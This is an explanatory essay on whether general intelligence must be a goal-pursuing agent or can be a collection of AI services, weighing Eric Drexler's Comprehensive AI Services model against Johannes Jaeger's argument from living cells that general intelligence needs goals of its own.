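# Must general intelligence be an agent, or can a collection of AI services count?

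## Services, tools, agents and general intelligence: what is being asked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, while narrow AI does one kind of job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. People who write about AGI have often pictured a single system that has goals, observes the world, makes a plan and carries it out. An alternative is a very large pool of AI programs that each do a limited job on request. One translates, another proves theorems, another designs aircraft parts, and some build new programs for jobs that nothing in the pool can do yet. Together they can do every cognitive task that a person can, but none has any purpose beyond its current job. Does the pool count as a general intelligence, or must a general intelligence pursue goals?

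Researchers disagree, and part of the trouble is that they use the same few words in different ways.

### Services and tools

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the software engineering term "service" for a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person or another program. For example, internet search serves the person who types the query, and in a self-driving car, the software that recognises pedestrians serves the software that steers. Large services are usually clients too, because they rely on narrower services for parts of their work.

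The word "service" also implies limits and an order of events. A service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, according to *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) describes the order as request and response, in which a client makes a request, the service responds, and control returns to the client.

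This doesn't specify how a service works internally, so a service provider may itself be an agent. Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), is a collection of services that covers nearly all tasks, including developing new services, and he counts agents among the products it can supply. If an autonomous system acts for no client, he thinks it is better to speak of goals than of services.

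"Tool" is a narrower term than "service". Holden Karnofsky's 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which set off a long dispute over "tool AI", distinguishes tools from agents. Both work out which action would score best on some measure, given their data, but a tool then shows the user the result, while an agent carries out the action. A program that answers a request with information is therefore both a tool and a service, but a taxi ride is a service that no tool in this sense can provide.

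### Agents

For philosophers, an agent is, very generally, a being with the capacity to act. The standard view ties action to intention, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show agency of a kind. AI researchers mostly use a less demanding concept. *Active Inference* (2026) traces this to two definitions that Wooldridge and Jennings offered around the turn of the century, a weak one, which the field inherited, and a strong one. Under the weak definition, an agent is software that runs independently, communicates, reacts to its surroundings and takes some initiative. Under the strong definition, it also has beliefs, intentions, emotions and an understanding of its obligations.

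An agent, in the sense most useful for this dispute, is a system that selects actions over time to bring about some outcome. This definition is broad enough to include some simple machines. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton treat agency as a profile across seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up ranks low on this profile, but they see little reason not to call it an agent.

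Other definitions of an agent require more. Foster requires a goal, a memory that lasts across interactions, a set of possible actions and observations, and a "policy generator", a component that produces the course of action while the system runs. A program that follows a fixed procedure does not meet this definition, however long it runs unattended, and neither does a language model with no memory. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires a measurable effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour and an awareness of state that persists between interactions. Neither definition requires the system to choose its own goal. Foster's agents get their goals from a human, who does not direct each action.

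### Goals, intentions and generality

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a goal as something an agent's behaviour must achieve or maintain. Achievement goals are transient. For example, a car's goal of reaching its destination no longer applies once it arrives. Maintenance goals, such as the car's safety constraints, hold throughout the drive.

Goals also differ in where they come from. A *given goal* is set by a user, a developer or another system. A *goal of its own* arises from the system's organisation or needs and is not set from outside. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of today's AI systems, which are free to form only subgoals and plans, whereas humans and other natural agents also form and revise their end goals. If a program invents a subgoal, such as finding a cheaper flight, to reach a given goal, the end goal is still given.

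*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) classifies agents by whether anyone has authority over them, in the form of a revocable mandate, regardless of where their goals came from. A program that learns a game by playing against itself therefore counts as autonomous because it acts on nobody's behalf, even though its designers chose the game.

An intention, in the sense used here, is a commitment to a plan that guides later choices, which is more than a goal or a strong desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word: intending to do something later, doing one thing with the intention of achieving another, and doing something intentionally. The first use is the relevant one, and the philosopher Michael Bratman approaches it through planning in *Two Faces of Intention*. People settle on plans in advance, sometimes choosing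 between options that attract them equally. A traveller who likes Lisbon and Porto equally well picks Lisbon. She then looks for flights there, turns down a dinner invitation for that week and stops considering Porto. Her plan still has many gaps, but according to Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), such partial plans settle practical questions, pose problems about means, filter the solutions and guide action.

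AI researchers adopted the idea in belief-desire-intention models. So a program can hold to a plan, in roughly this functional sense, while serving someone else's end. "Independent intention", a phrase used in this dispute, has the stronger meaning of a commitment to an end that nobody else gave the system.

General intelligence is the least precise of these terms. Generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose fourth level covers the majority of human cognitive task domains and whose fifth covers all of them. "Intelligence" is also ambiguous, since, as Drexler points out, people call a child intelligent for her capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for his competence. A collection of services might qualify because it can already do every task, or because it can gain the ability to do the rest. Some formal definitions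 define intelligence as a property of agents.

### One route planner, four versions

A single product, built four ways, shows how these words come apart.

| Version | Who set the goal | Who acts | How long the goal lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a route | The traveller | The traveller | Until the map appears |
| Drives there when told to | The traveller | The car | One trip |
| Arranges a week of travel from one instruction | The traveller, once; the system adds subgoals | The system | Until the week is over |
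| Decides for itself where to go | Nobody outside the system | The system | Until the system drops or replaces it |

Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is an existing version that shows a route. The software considers several routes, scores them on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A traveller who dislikes the answer can change a setting and get another. One could say the program has a goal while it does this, but only for about a second.

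Once the software is driving, it makes many steering and braking decisions that the passenger never approves. Chai and Railton remark that driverless taxis could not serve the public efficiently if riders had to specify every action, and that some decisions come too fast for anyone to consult a human. The car's goals come from the passenger, who names the destination, and from the manufacturer, who set safety rules that still apply after the trip. The labels "service" and "agent" also begin to overlap here, since Drexler lists driving among the services that AI can provide to people, and Chai and Railton count the self-driving car as an agent.

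In the third version, the traveller types only "a week in Portugal in May, two people, under 2,000 euros", and the system has to decide the rest. It compares flights, takes account of her dislike of early departures, books hotels near railway stations and, when the airline cancels the return flight on the fifth day, finds another. Chai and Railton describe a smaller example, an agent that is asked to buy a film ticket and checks schedules, reviews and the user's preferences before it pays. The travel system has all of Foster's ingredients, including a course of action that did not exist before the request. It even has something like an intention in Bratman's sense, because booking a hotel in Lisbon for Tuesday rules out spending Tuesday in Faro.

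A goal can last longer without becoming the system's own. If the traveller replaces her request with a standing instruction to keep her travel in order, the system might notice news of a rail strike at three in the morning and rebook her without a new request. Dias Ferreira calls this proactive agency, and contrasts it with most current systems, which wait for an outside trigger such as a request or a schedule. The goal now has no end date, but it is still the traveller's, and she can withdraw it.

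A car that decides for itself where to go is easy to confuse with one that picks a destination on request. A car that heads for the coast because its owner said "surprise me" is still working on a given goal. To have a goal of its own, it would have to set out unasked, and not to serve a client, because of some aim or need that arose in it. Whether a drive that a developer deliberately built in would count as the system's own is one of the harder questions in the dispute.

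### What "agency" covers

"Agency" means at least three things in these examples. The car is the first example that acts without step-by-step approval. It is also the first that pursues an outcome over time, though only in a small way, and the system that arranges a week does this more clearly. Only the system that picks its own destination has goals of its own.

The example adds these properties one after another, but a system could gain them in a different order or have only some of them. A travel planner could work on the same trip for months and still have little freedom, because it has to ask before every payment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from agency for this reason. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user, so an agent that crunches numbers in the background with no supervision can have a lot of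 it. Agency concerns whether the agent can change its environment through tools. It is also possible to have plenty of goals of one's own and very little freedom to act on them, as a prisoner does.

Published work often conflates these. In its experiments on how people assign blame, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varies a single quality, self-directedness, which includes both freedom from outside control and generating one's own goals. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes a contrasting usage, "agent-for", in which an agent acts for a purpose that matters to somebody else. A human travel agent is an agent in this sense because the holiday belongs to the client.

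So saying that a collection of services contains no agents could mean several things. A collection that includes the week-long travel planner contains a system that acts unsupervised and pursues an outcome over time, but the collection may still contain nothing with a goal of its own.

### Three questions in one

The sentence "AGI must be an agent" has a similar problem, since people use it to answer three different questions.

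Whether a collection of AI services counts as general intelligence is a conceptual question. Two people could agree on every fact about a collection, including which tasks it completes and how its parts call on one another, and still disagree about whether to call it generally intelligent. Further tests would not settle their disagreement. The two people would have to argue about what "intelligence" means and what the concept is for.

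Whether a collection of AI services could be fully general without agents depends on what tasks require. Translating a page takes one exchange, but a research programme may run for years and change its aims along the way. It is unclear whether bounded services could manage such a programme without some component that maintains an aim throughout. An answer also has to specify which kind of agency is excluded, because ruling out anything that acts unsupervised is a far stricter condition than ruling out anything that has goals of its own.

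Whether developers will build agents is a forecasting question, and the answer depends on cost, convenience, competition and law. Even if agents turned out to be unnecessary, developers could still build them.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AI may not strictly need to be an agent to reach superhuman performance, but expects the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents. Someone else might accept that a collection of services without goals could do every job, but refuse to call it intelligent.

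There are four positions on these questions. Drexler and those who follow him hold that a collection of AI services counts as general intelligence if it is broad enough and can develop new services. Others hold that a system must have its own goals to be generally intelligent. A third group expects developers to turn useful AI into agents however general intelligence is defined, as Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues. The fourth position is that a network of models, tools and people can be generally intelligent as a whole, even if no single member is.

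## The case that a collection of services is general intelligence

Drexler considers an intelligence general if it has an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and so to perform new tasks. A school-leaver who can do very few jobs has this ability, but a machine that could do ten thousand jobs and never learn another would lack it.

He then treats developing a capability as a job in its own right. Suppose an archive wants a program that reads eighteenth-century handwriting. An engineer collects samples, trains a model, tests it and hands it over. If AI can do the engineer's work, that work becomes another service, with a client and a finished product. A collection that includes this service can keep adding new ones as clients ask for them. The collection then has the open-ended ability, even though the handwriting reader only reads handwriting. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is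 such a collection, and Drexler concludes that it would itself be general intelligence.

Services that develop other services must themselves be developed. Drexler calls this regress "loopy, not infinite" because such services can build and improve one another, much as machine tools make the parts for better machine tools.

In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" (CAIS) takes the place of "general", and that he avoided the term AGI because people who use it usually mean an agent. In the report, he writes that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, for example as infeasible. This makes part of his conclusion true by definition, since no agent can do more than a collection that covers everything. Most of his supporting arguments are about whether anyone could build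 such a collection, which the definition doesn't settle.

Drexler also offers a test case, a coordinated pool of AI resources that can together do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss AI tasks in ordinary conversation, design and build self-driving cars, spacecraft and AI systems, and automate the development of the next generation of AI for designing AI. He thinks people would be inclined to call this general, high-level AI, although none of its tasks differs fundamentally from translating, driving or designing neural networks, which existing systems do without being regarded as minds. This is an appeal to intuition, and a reader who thinks that intelligence requires a point of view or a purpose may not share it. The ability to automate AI development matters most to his argument, because without it the pool would have only a large but fixed set of skills.

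### Learning and competence

Drexler thinks people expect a general intelligence to be a single system because they habitually treat learning and competence as one thing. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar definition. Drexler reads both as describing competence and leaving out the capacity to learn. Even a person can stop learning and remain competent, and he gives the example of a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug. She can still solve hard problems, and people would still call her intelligent.

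This separation is standard practice in machines. Engineers train a model, then distribute copies that no longer change. Reinforcement learning, for instance, uses numerical rewards to shape a system's behaviour during training, but the finished system works without them. Drexler contrasts this with people as follows:

| Question | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Can one system learn and another do the work? | No, each person does both | Yes |
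| Whose experience feeds the learning? | The learner's own, one event after another | That of many systems at once |
| Does experience always bring learning? | Yes, by nature | Only if developers want it to |
| How does a skill pass to others? | Through teaching and study | By copying a file |

A human surgeon has to learn surgery herself before she can perform it, but in a collection of services, one system can do the learning and another can operate. Self-driving cars already work roughly like this. A central development system, which never drives, can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and send the result to every car, so the cars themselves don't have to be good learners.

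Drexler accepts that one system can combine learning and action, and some jobs seem to demand it, such as teaching a pupil whose difficulties only emerge during the lesson. He even finds it plausible that human-like learning, through open-ended exploration of the world, is essential for developing a general ability to learn. He denies only that human-like goals would come with such learning.

### Improvement without a self

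The ability to develop new capabilities would matter little if it soon ran out. Good argued that once machines were better than people at designing machines, they would design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers mostly pictured this as a single agent rewriting itself. If that were the only route to rapid improvement, the most capable AI would be an agent rather than a collection of services.

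Drexler replies that if advances in AI can automate all human tasks, they can also automate the parts of AI research that machines can't yet do, because those are human tasks too. This work includes inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of it requires a system that can do everything. A better chip speeds up the search for network designs, which may in turn yield a better chip designer. The technology therefore improves recursively without any system having to improve itself.

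By 2017, he could point to early examples, since researchers had automated searches for network designs and training algorithms. In the talk, Drexler recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network trains, would always need human judgement. A DeepMind paper then showed a system doing this better than people. But humans still had to define the options these searches covered, and Drexler expected the field to depend on human insight for some time.

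The deduction is valid, but its first premise, that AI can automate every human task, is a strong assumption. Someone who doubts it has no reason to accept the conclusion about research. The deduction also treats research as a set of tasks, but part of a researcher's job is deciding which tasks are worth doing.

Drexler also thinks that whether something counts as "self-improvement" depends partly on how it is described. When new code automatically replaces old code, people may call the process self-modification if it is convenient to regard it as internal to one system. But drawing a boundary around a set of development processes doesn't make them simpler, so he sees no advantage in building them into an agent. A critic could use the same point to draw the boundary around the whole collection of services, which would then count as modifying itself.

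### A map of tasks

Even a collection with a million services is useless if requests don't reach the right ones. Drexler proposes giving every task and every service a position in the same space. Deep-learning systems already represent words, images and products as embeddings, which are lists of tens to thousands of numbers, arranged so that similar things get similar lists. A request's embedding would encode the kind of work (vision, language, planning), the subject, the form of the output and conditions such as speed. A service's embedding would encode what it can do. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

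$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert},$$

where $q$ is the request's list of numbers and $k$ is the service's. It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and it is close to 0 for two random directions in a space with many dimensions.

In a toy space, three numbers represent how much a task involves language, medicine and images. A request to translate a vaccination leaflet is at (3, 2, 0), a general translator at (3, 0, 0) and an X-ray reader at (0, 2, 3). The request scores 0.83 with the translator and 0.31 with the X-ray reader, so it goes to the translator.

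Drexler pictures each service as a tile covering a region of the space of tasks, with broader services as larger tiles. A gap between tiles is a set of tasks that no service can do yet. A request that falls into a gap drops to a layer of services that train new models for new tasks. If they can't help, it drops to a deeper layer of services that do AI research, trying out new designs, training methods and data. The deeper layers cover more tasks but respond more slowly, and using them for the first time takes data and computing power.

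Drexler considers this picture useful even if engineers find a better way to match tasks with services, but he offers evidence that this method is practical. One search algorithm could find the hundred nearest neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds on a single processor, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. A similar process can happen inside a single model. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands, and these networks specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles.

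These examples show that finding the nearest item takes little computation, but they don't show that the nearest service can do the job. A retailer can learn from a vast record of purchases, whereas a task that nobody has attempted has no record of which service did it well. Many requests also need several services in the right order, which Drexler leaves to further services that coordinate others.

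*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) makes a more recent case for specialists. It considers it intractable to develop a single model that performs best at every task, and compares patching a generalist to forcing a family doctor to perform brain surgery. But this is an argument about quality, and a family doctor who can't perform brain surgery may still be generally intelligent.

### A translator for a new language

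Language translation is Drexler's favourite example of a service. A translator takes in text, puts out text, and is then finished. Knowing more history, chemistry and psychology would make it better at translating, but wouldn't give it any other task. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex blog post reviewing his report, describes a hypothetical superintelligent Google Translate that handles multilingual puns in hundreds of languages but is still just a translation app.

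Building a translator takes more steps. Suppose a nurse asks for her clinic's vaccination leaflets in a language with 40,000 speakers, and no service in the collection translates into it. The collection does have a translator for a related language, which could help. Drexler lists eight development services, and the request might pass through them as follows.

| Service | What it does here | Where its goal comes from | When the goal ends |
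|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting requests | Turns the nurse's sentence into a specification | The nurse | When the specification is complete |
| Requesting clarifications | Asks which dialect her patients read | The interpreting service | When she answers |
| Modelling human concerns | Predicts what patients and speakers would object to | Whichever service asks | After each prediction |
| Suggesting implementations | Offers to adapt the related translator or train a new one, with prices | The specification | When the clinic chooses |
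| Developing and testing | Collects sentences, trains the model and tests it | The clinic's choice | When the model passes or the budget runs out |
| Monitoring | Checks the translator's output for errors | The operator | When the operator retires the translator |
| Assessing feedback | Separates real errors from matters of taste | The operator | When it has sorted the complaints |
| Upgrading and testing | Retrains the model on corrected sentences | The operator, through a rule about error rates | When the new version passes |

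Every goal in the table comes either directly from a person or from another service working on a person's request. The interpreting service asks about dialects only because the nurse wants leaflets her patients can read. The finished translator gets a new goal with each text and keeps it only until the translation is done.

Monitoring has no natural end, because the operator wants the translator to stay accurate for as long as anyone uses it. An engineer could split the monitoring into nightly checks that each finish by morning, but the operator would still have the same aim after each check ended.

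A program that coordinates the services is also a special case, because it is an agent in the broad sense. Collecting sentences from speakers of a small language might take months, and throughout that time the coordinator has to keep track of what the clinic ordered, notice when recordings are late and find another speaker. Its goal, however, belongs to the clinic and ends on delivery. People could do the coordinating instead, but then the collection of services would not be comprehensive.

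### Agents as products

Drexler's position allows some of the services to be agents. He counts agents among the products of CAIS, though he would like them to be stable, with bounded goals. In the 2018 talk he said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed towards goals. By that standard, self-driving cars and many other services that people want are agents. His clearest example of a non-agent is the translator, which he described as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another.

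He claims, then, that generality belongs to the collection as a whole, which can do any task because it can develop the abilities it lacks. No single member needs to have every ability and pursue goals across all of them. He argues separately that joining services doesn't turn them into one system with a single utility function, and that general agents would add little value.

Drexler thought someone would probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevented it, because comprehensive services would make such agents easier to build and so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warned that people could use services to do harm, and that services working together might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

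### After large language models

The report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model. Such models learn from enormous amounts of text, and a single one can translate, summarise, converse and write code. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years later, agrees with many parts of the report but objects that it neglected foundation models, the broad models that developers adapt to many uses. According to the post, the report gave the impression, perhaps against Drexler's intention, of an economy in which developers train a model from scratch for every task.

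By 2023 Drexler had accepted much of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he now saw that one general model can fill many narrow roles if developers train it a little further for each or give it suitable instructions. He conceded that this weakened, though not decisively, his argument that packing broad abilities into a single system adds needless complexity. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that developers were likely to build them. He felt that his view of learning and competence had been confirmed, since these models had learned a lot about the world without acting in it.

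One argument from the 2018 talk has held up less well. Drexler doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything, because he couldn't see what reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling a tennis-playing robot. Predicting the next piece of text turned out to cover both chemistry and Greek. In his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he writes that training models on "everything" at once has proved unexpectedly powerful, and adds in a note that he had no idea how strong and general language models could be.

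These concessions weaken the claim that no member of the collection is general, because a large language model can at least attempt most tasks that involve text. They do much less to weaken the claim that general intelligence needn't be an agent, because a broad model that answers a request and stops is still a service working on goals it was given. If anything, Drexler's opponents now have to explain why such a model isn't generally intelligent, and they can no longer argue that it is too narrow.

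His later essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* treats generality as a speciality of its own, with large models interpreting requests, keeping track of the context and delegating parts of the work to smaller specialists. The essay supports this with a calculation about training. The computing power needed to train a model grows with the number of parameters, $N$, multiplied by the amount of training data, $D$. The best results come from increasing $D$ in proportion to $N$, so the computing power needed grows roughly as $N^2$. A model a tenth of the size therefore needs about a hundredth of the computing power. The computing power used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train a hundred models with 50 billion each, which together would have ten times as many parameters.

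That tenfold gain is probably an upper limit, since a hundred specialists would each have to learn the same grammar and much of the same common sense. Drexler also describes work that the calculation leaves out. Experts have to select the training data and judge the results, and something has to choose the right specialist and keep track of the context as tasks pass between models. He expects AI to take over more of this work. As an example of coordination, he cites Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

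The overall organisation has also changed. The earlier map of tasks was fairly flat, and each request went to the nearest service. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum after the rise of language models, Drexler asks how people could accomplish consequential tasks by organising AI systems that usually do approximately what humans intend. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his essays, competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out bounded tasks on fixed budgets, and further systems assess the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler compares this to how institutions put spacecraft on the Moon, though no one person understood everything.

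In the same summary he calls intelligence a resource, not an entity, but allows that someone may still develop unified agents. *The Platform*, another of his essays, replaces "general intelligence" with "general implementation capacity", meaning humans' ability to achieve broad goals by designing, developing, deploying and adapting complex systems. Under this description the generality belongs partly to the people who use the services, whereas in 2019 he attributed it to the collection alone.

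### Is building a solver the same as doing the task?

Drexler's argument depends on counting the ability to develop a service as the ability to do the task. In everyday speech these are different abilities. Someone who could learn Portuguese in a year can't yet speak it. Drexler himself distinguishes learning from competence, and he acknowledges in the report that limits on time, information and resources rule out universal competence, however good the learning algorithm. So the collection can do any task only in the sense that, with enough time and resources, it can develop a service that does it.

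Needing time to learn a new skill shouldn't by itself disqualify a collection of services from being generally intelligent. A person counts as generally intelligent even though she would need six years to become a doctor, and Drexler's figures for machines are much shorter. He estimated that a system running on hardware that cost about $150,000 in 2017 could learn to recognise images or speech in hours and to translate in weeks, while people take months or years. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he suggests that the whole cycle of spotting a missing skill, creating data, training a model and putting it to use could shrink from months to hours when performance metrics are good and risks are low. Those conditions are demanding, since a peace plan, for example, can't be scored the way a translation can be scored against human translations.

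People also handle small surprises immediately. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen can find the pans, work out the oven and make dinner that evening. A collection of services could not do this if it had to train a new model whenever a request fell slightly outside the tasks its services cover, however quickly it trained. It needs services broad enough to handle unfamiliar requests without further training, and language models can often do so from instructions alone. These models, which Drexler failed to foresee, therefore fix a weakness in his original proposal.

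A lack of data can be harder to overcome than a lack of time. To build the nurse's translator, a service can pay speakers to translate a few thousand sentences. But there may be no examples to collect for the first repair of a new kind of reactor, and a simulation is only as good as its builders' understanding of the reactor. Drexler points out that people can learn from single examples, and he expects that AI with broad human-level competence could too, almost by definition. That may be right, but it describes what a general system would have to do and isn't evidence that a collection of services would be able to do it.

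Drexler relies on spreading training costs over many uses, which works for tasks that recur. If a translator costs $50,000 to develop, development adds five cents a page when the clinic and its neighbours translate a million pages, but $50,000 when the nurse wants a single letter translated. A client could still pay that much for a one-off task, but the price is a reason to prefer a broad system that already does the job passably.

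Drexler's definition also risks implying that a single service can be generally intelligent. A superb developer of AI services would meet it even if it were the only member of its collection and had not yet built anything. Drexler answers that the capacity to develop services is a pool of functions supplied by many narrower services, such as design, testing and security. The claim that no member is general therefore depends on whether development divides this way, with no part that has to understand the whole project.

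Being able to build a solver for a task is close enough to being able to do the task if the task recurs, can wait, and comes with examples or a way to score the results. Human professions also acquire most of their skills this way. But building a solver isn't enough for tasks that are urgent, unique or hard to score, so on those the collection is only as general as its broadest services.

Drexler's collection of services doesn't start work until someone makes a request. That request can be for ideas, since the collection includes consulting services that propose new products.

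## The case that general intelligence needs goals of its own

A collection of AI services acts only on request, and some biologists and philosophers think this rules it out as a general intelligence. Besides solving the problems that others bring them, people notice problems themselves, decide which matter, and give up goals that turn out to be mistaken. On this view, a system that depends on its users to do all this has only part of general intelligence, however many tasks it can do.

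### An argument from living cells

Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, bases a detailed version of this view on biology. He starts from seven traits of general intelligence, which he takes from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, "autonomously defining and adjusting goals", dealing with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He thinks that only the first three can be properly formalised. His argument about goals runs as follows:

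1. General intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals.
2. Organisms can do this because they have to maintain themselves.
3. Algorithms don't maintain themselves, and their goals come from people.
4. So algorithms are not generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows only if self-maintaining systems are the only ones that can set their own goals. Jaeger accepts this stronger claim, writing that without a drive towards self-preservation there is no natural agency, "and without agency no true general intelligence".

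A living cell shows what Jaeger means by self-maintenance. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats, which the cell uses to build a membrane. Transporter proteins in the membrane maintain the chemical conditions that proteins need to fold into working shapes. Each part helps to produce the others, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-making. If this process stops, the cell dies, so some things are good or bad for the cell itself. Its first goal is to stay alive, although "nobody told it to do so". None of this requires thought, and Jaeger holds that even a bacterium swimming towards food acts on its own behalf.

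A program has nothing comparable at stake, since its owner can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it runs. Jaeger grants that some programs choose among tasks without human intervention, but says people still supply the instructions, the objectives and the data. He says the same of large language models, whose task of completing text is very broad but still came from their developers. *Agency at the Interface* (2025) similarly places biological and artificial systems on a spectrum of agency according to whether they generate their own constraints or satisfy objectives someone else specified.

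Jaeger concedes that computers can simulate self-making. The mathematician John von Neumann showed decades ago that patterns in a grid of simple cells can copy themselves, and later researchers wrote programs that redefine their own rules as they run. But Jaeger gives two reasons for thinking that a simulation would still fall short. The first is the biologist Robert Rosen's mathematical argument that any simulation of an organism must leave out some of what the organism can do. The second is that computers keep software and hardware separate, while a cell's genes help build the machinery that reads them. To match this, a program would have to generate its own hardware, according to its own goals. Jaeger therefore expects that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biology lab.

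So the third premise is mainly about computers as engineers build them now. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes the more permissive view that a system is a genuine agent if it functions like one. It lists five requirements: a drive to protect its own continued operation, the ability to start actions itself, beliefs and intentions that persist over time, some responsiveness to reasons, and a stable personality. It claims only that future AI could meet them. If it did, Jaeger could answer that a drive installed by an engineer still came from outside. But the bacterium didn't choose its drive either, since evolution installed it. He would have to explain why evolution can make a goal the system's own but an engineer can't. On rival accounts, such as the philosopher Nicholas Shea's, purposes can also come from learning.

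### Whether goal-setting belongs in the definition

Drexler's side would reject the first premise. Listing goal-setting among the traits of general intelligence doesn't show that it belongs there, and anyone who thinks a collection of services could qualify will use a different list. Roitblat's phrase is also ambiguous between subgoals and end goals. The travel system that replaces a cancelled flight defines and adjusts subgoals without consulting anyone, but Jaeger needs the phrase to cover end goals.

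Jaeger goes beyond the list with an argument based on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every problem comes with a starting position, a target and a set of permitted steps. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and one has to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it. This threatens an infinite regress, because a system that narrows its search to what is relevant first has to search for what is relevant, and that search has to be narrowed too. Jaeger thinks that organisms escape the regress because they need things, so some features of the world matter to them from the start, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm.

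His own example suggests another solution. A bacterium responds to sugar without working out that sugar is relevant, because it inherited a mechanism that helped its ancestors leave more descendants. Training can likewise give a program a sense of what tends to be relevant, without the program needing anything. Needs also help very little with the problems people call intellectual, such as a historian's choice of which archive box to open first.

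Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, reach a conclusion close to Jaeger's first premise without relying on self-preservation. They argue that defining a goal means defining a problem, so a system with a fixed goal can be intelligent from only one perspective. In their view, a "universal goal" that covered everything would be absurd, because actions that served one part would harm another. They conclude that general intelligence starts with forming or identifying the problems to be solved.

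This is a good reason to count finding problems as part of general intelligence, but a weaker reason to require a system to have goals of its own. A general system has to be able to take up any goal, as a lawyer takes up her clients' cases, but it doesn't have to pursue them all at once. The task it is given can also be to turn a vague worry into a problem that someone could solve. If a clinic asks why so few people come to be vaccinated, a service has to find out whether the cause is the opening hours, the bus timetable or a rumour, each of which would lead to different work.

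Some people also get nearly all their tasks from others. A conscript may spend two years doing only what officers tell him to do, without becoming less intelligent. Bruiger (2021) writes in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that even an enslaved person, however devoted to the master, still has the goal of living. The conscript, too, wants to get home alive, and he decides for himself whom to trust and what to think about on guard duty. He remains intelligent when he isn't free to act on his own goals, but because he still has them, his case doesn't show that a person could be intelligent without them.

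A cleaner test would be a woman who, after an illness, never starts anything unprompted and wants nothing in particular, but who still solves equations, interprets poems and advises on other people's quarrels as well as ever when asked. Many people would say she had lost her motivation but kept her intelligence. Jaeger could reply that her cells still maintain themselves, so she still has the most basic goal of any organism. That is true, but her metabolism only keeps her alive to solve the equations and doesn't help her choose the method. Bruiger himself remarks that the tasks of a conscious person are not necessarily those of the biological organism, which makes it harder to derive the person's abilities from the organism's needs.

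One can also accept Jaeger's biology and reject his conclusion. Like Jaeger, *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) reserves full agency for self-producing organisms. But it presents this as a reason for AI research to rely less on the idea of an agent, which it argues can obscure how systems such as language models work.

### Uses that no list contains

If needs gave organisms an ability that no program without needs could have, the case would no longer depend on a definition. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that seeing new uses for things is such an ability. They use the psychologist James Gibson's word "affordance" for what the environment offers an agent, whether helpful or obstructive, such as a step that can be climbed or a locked door that prevents entry.

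A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block drives a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis, a wine rack, a paperweight or a hard corner for cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues call the uses of a screwdriver indefinite rather than infinite, so nobody could list them all in advance. New uses depend on people's goals, which change as people discover new uses.

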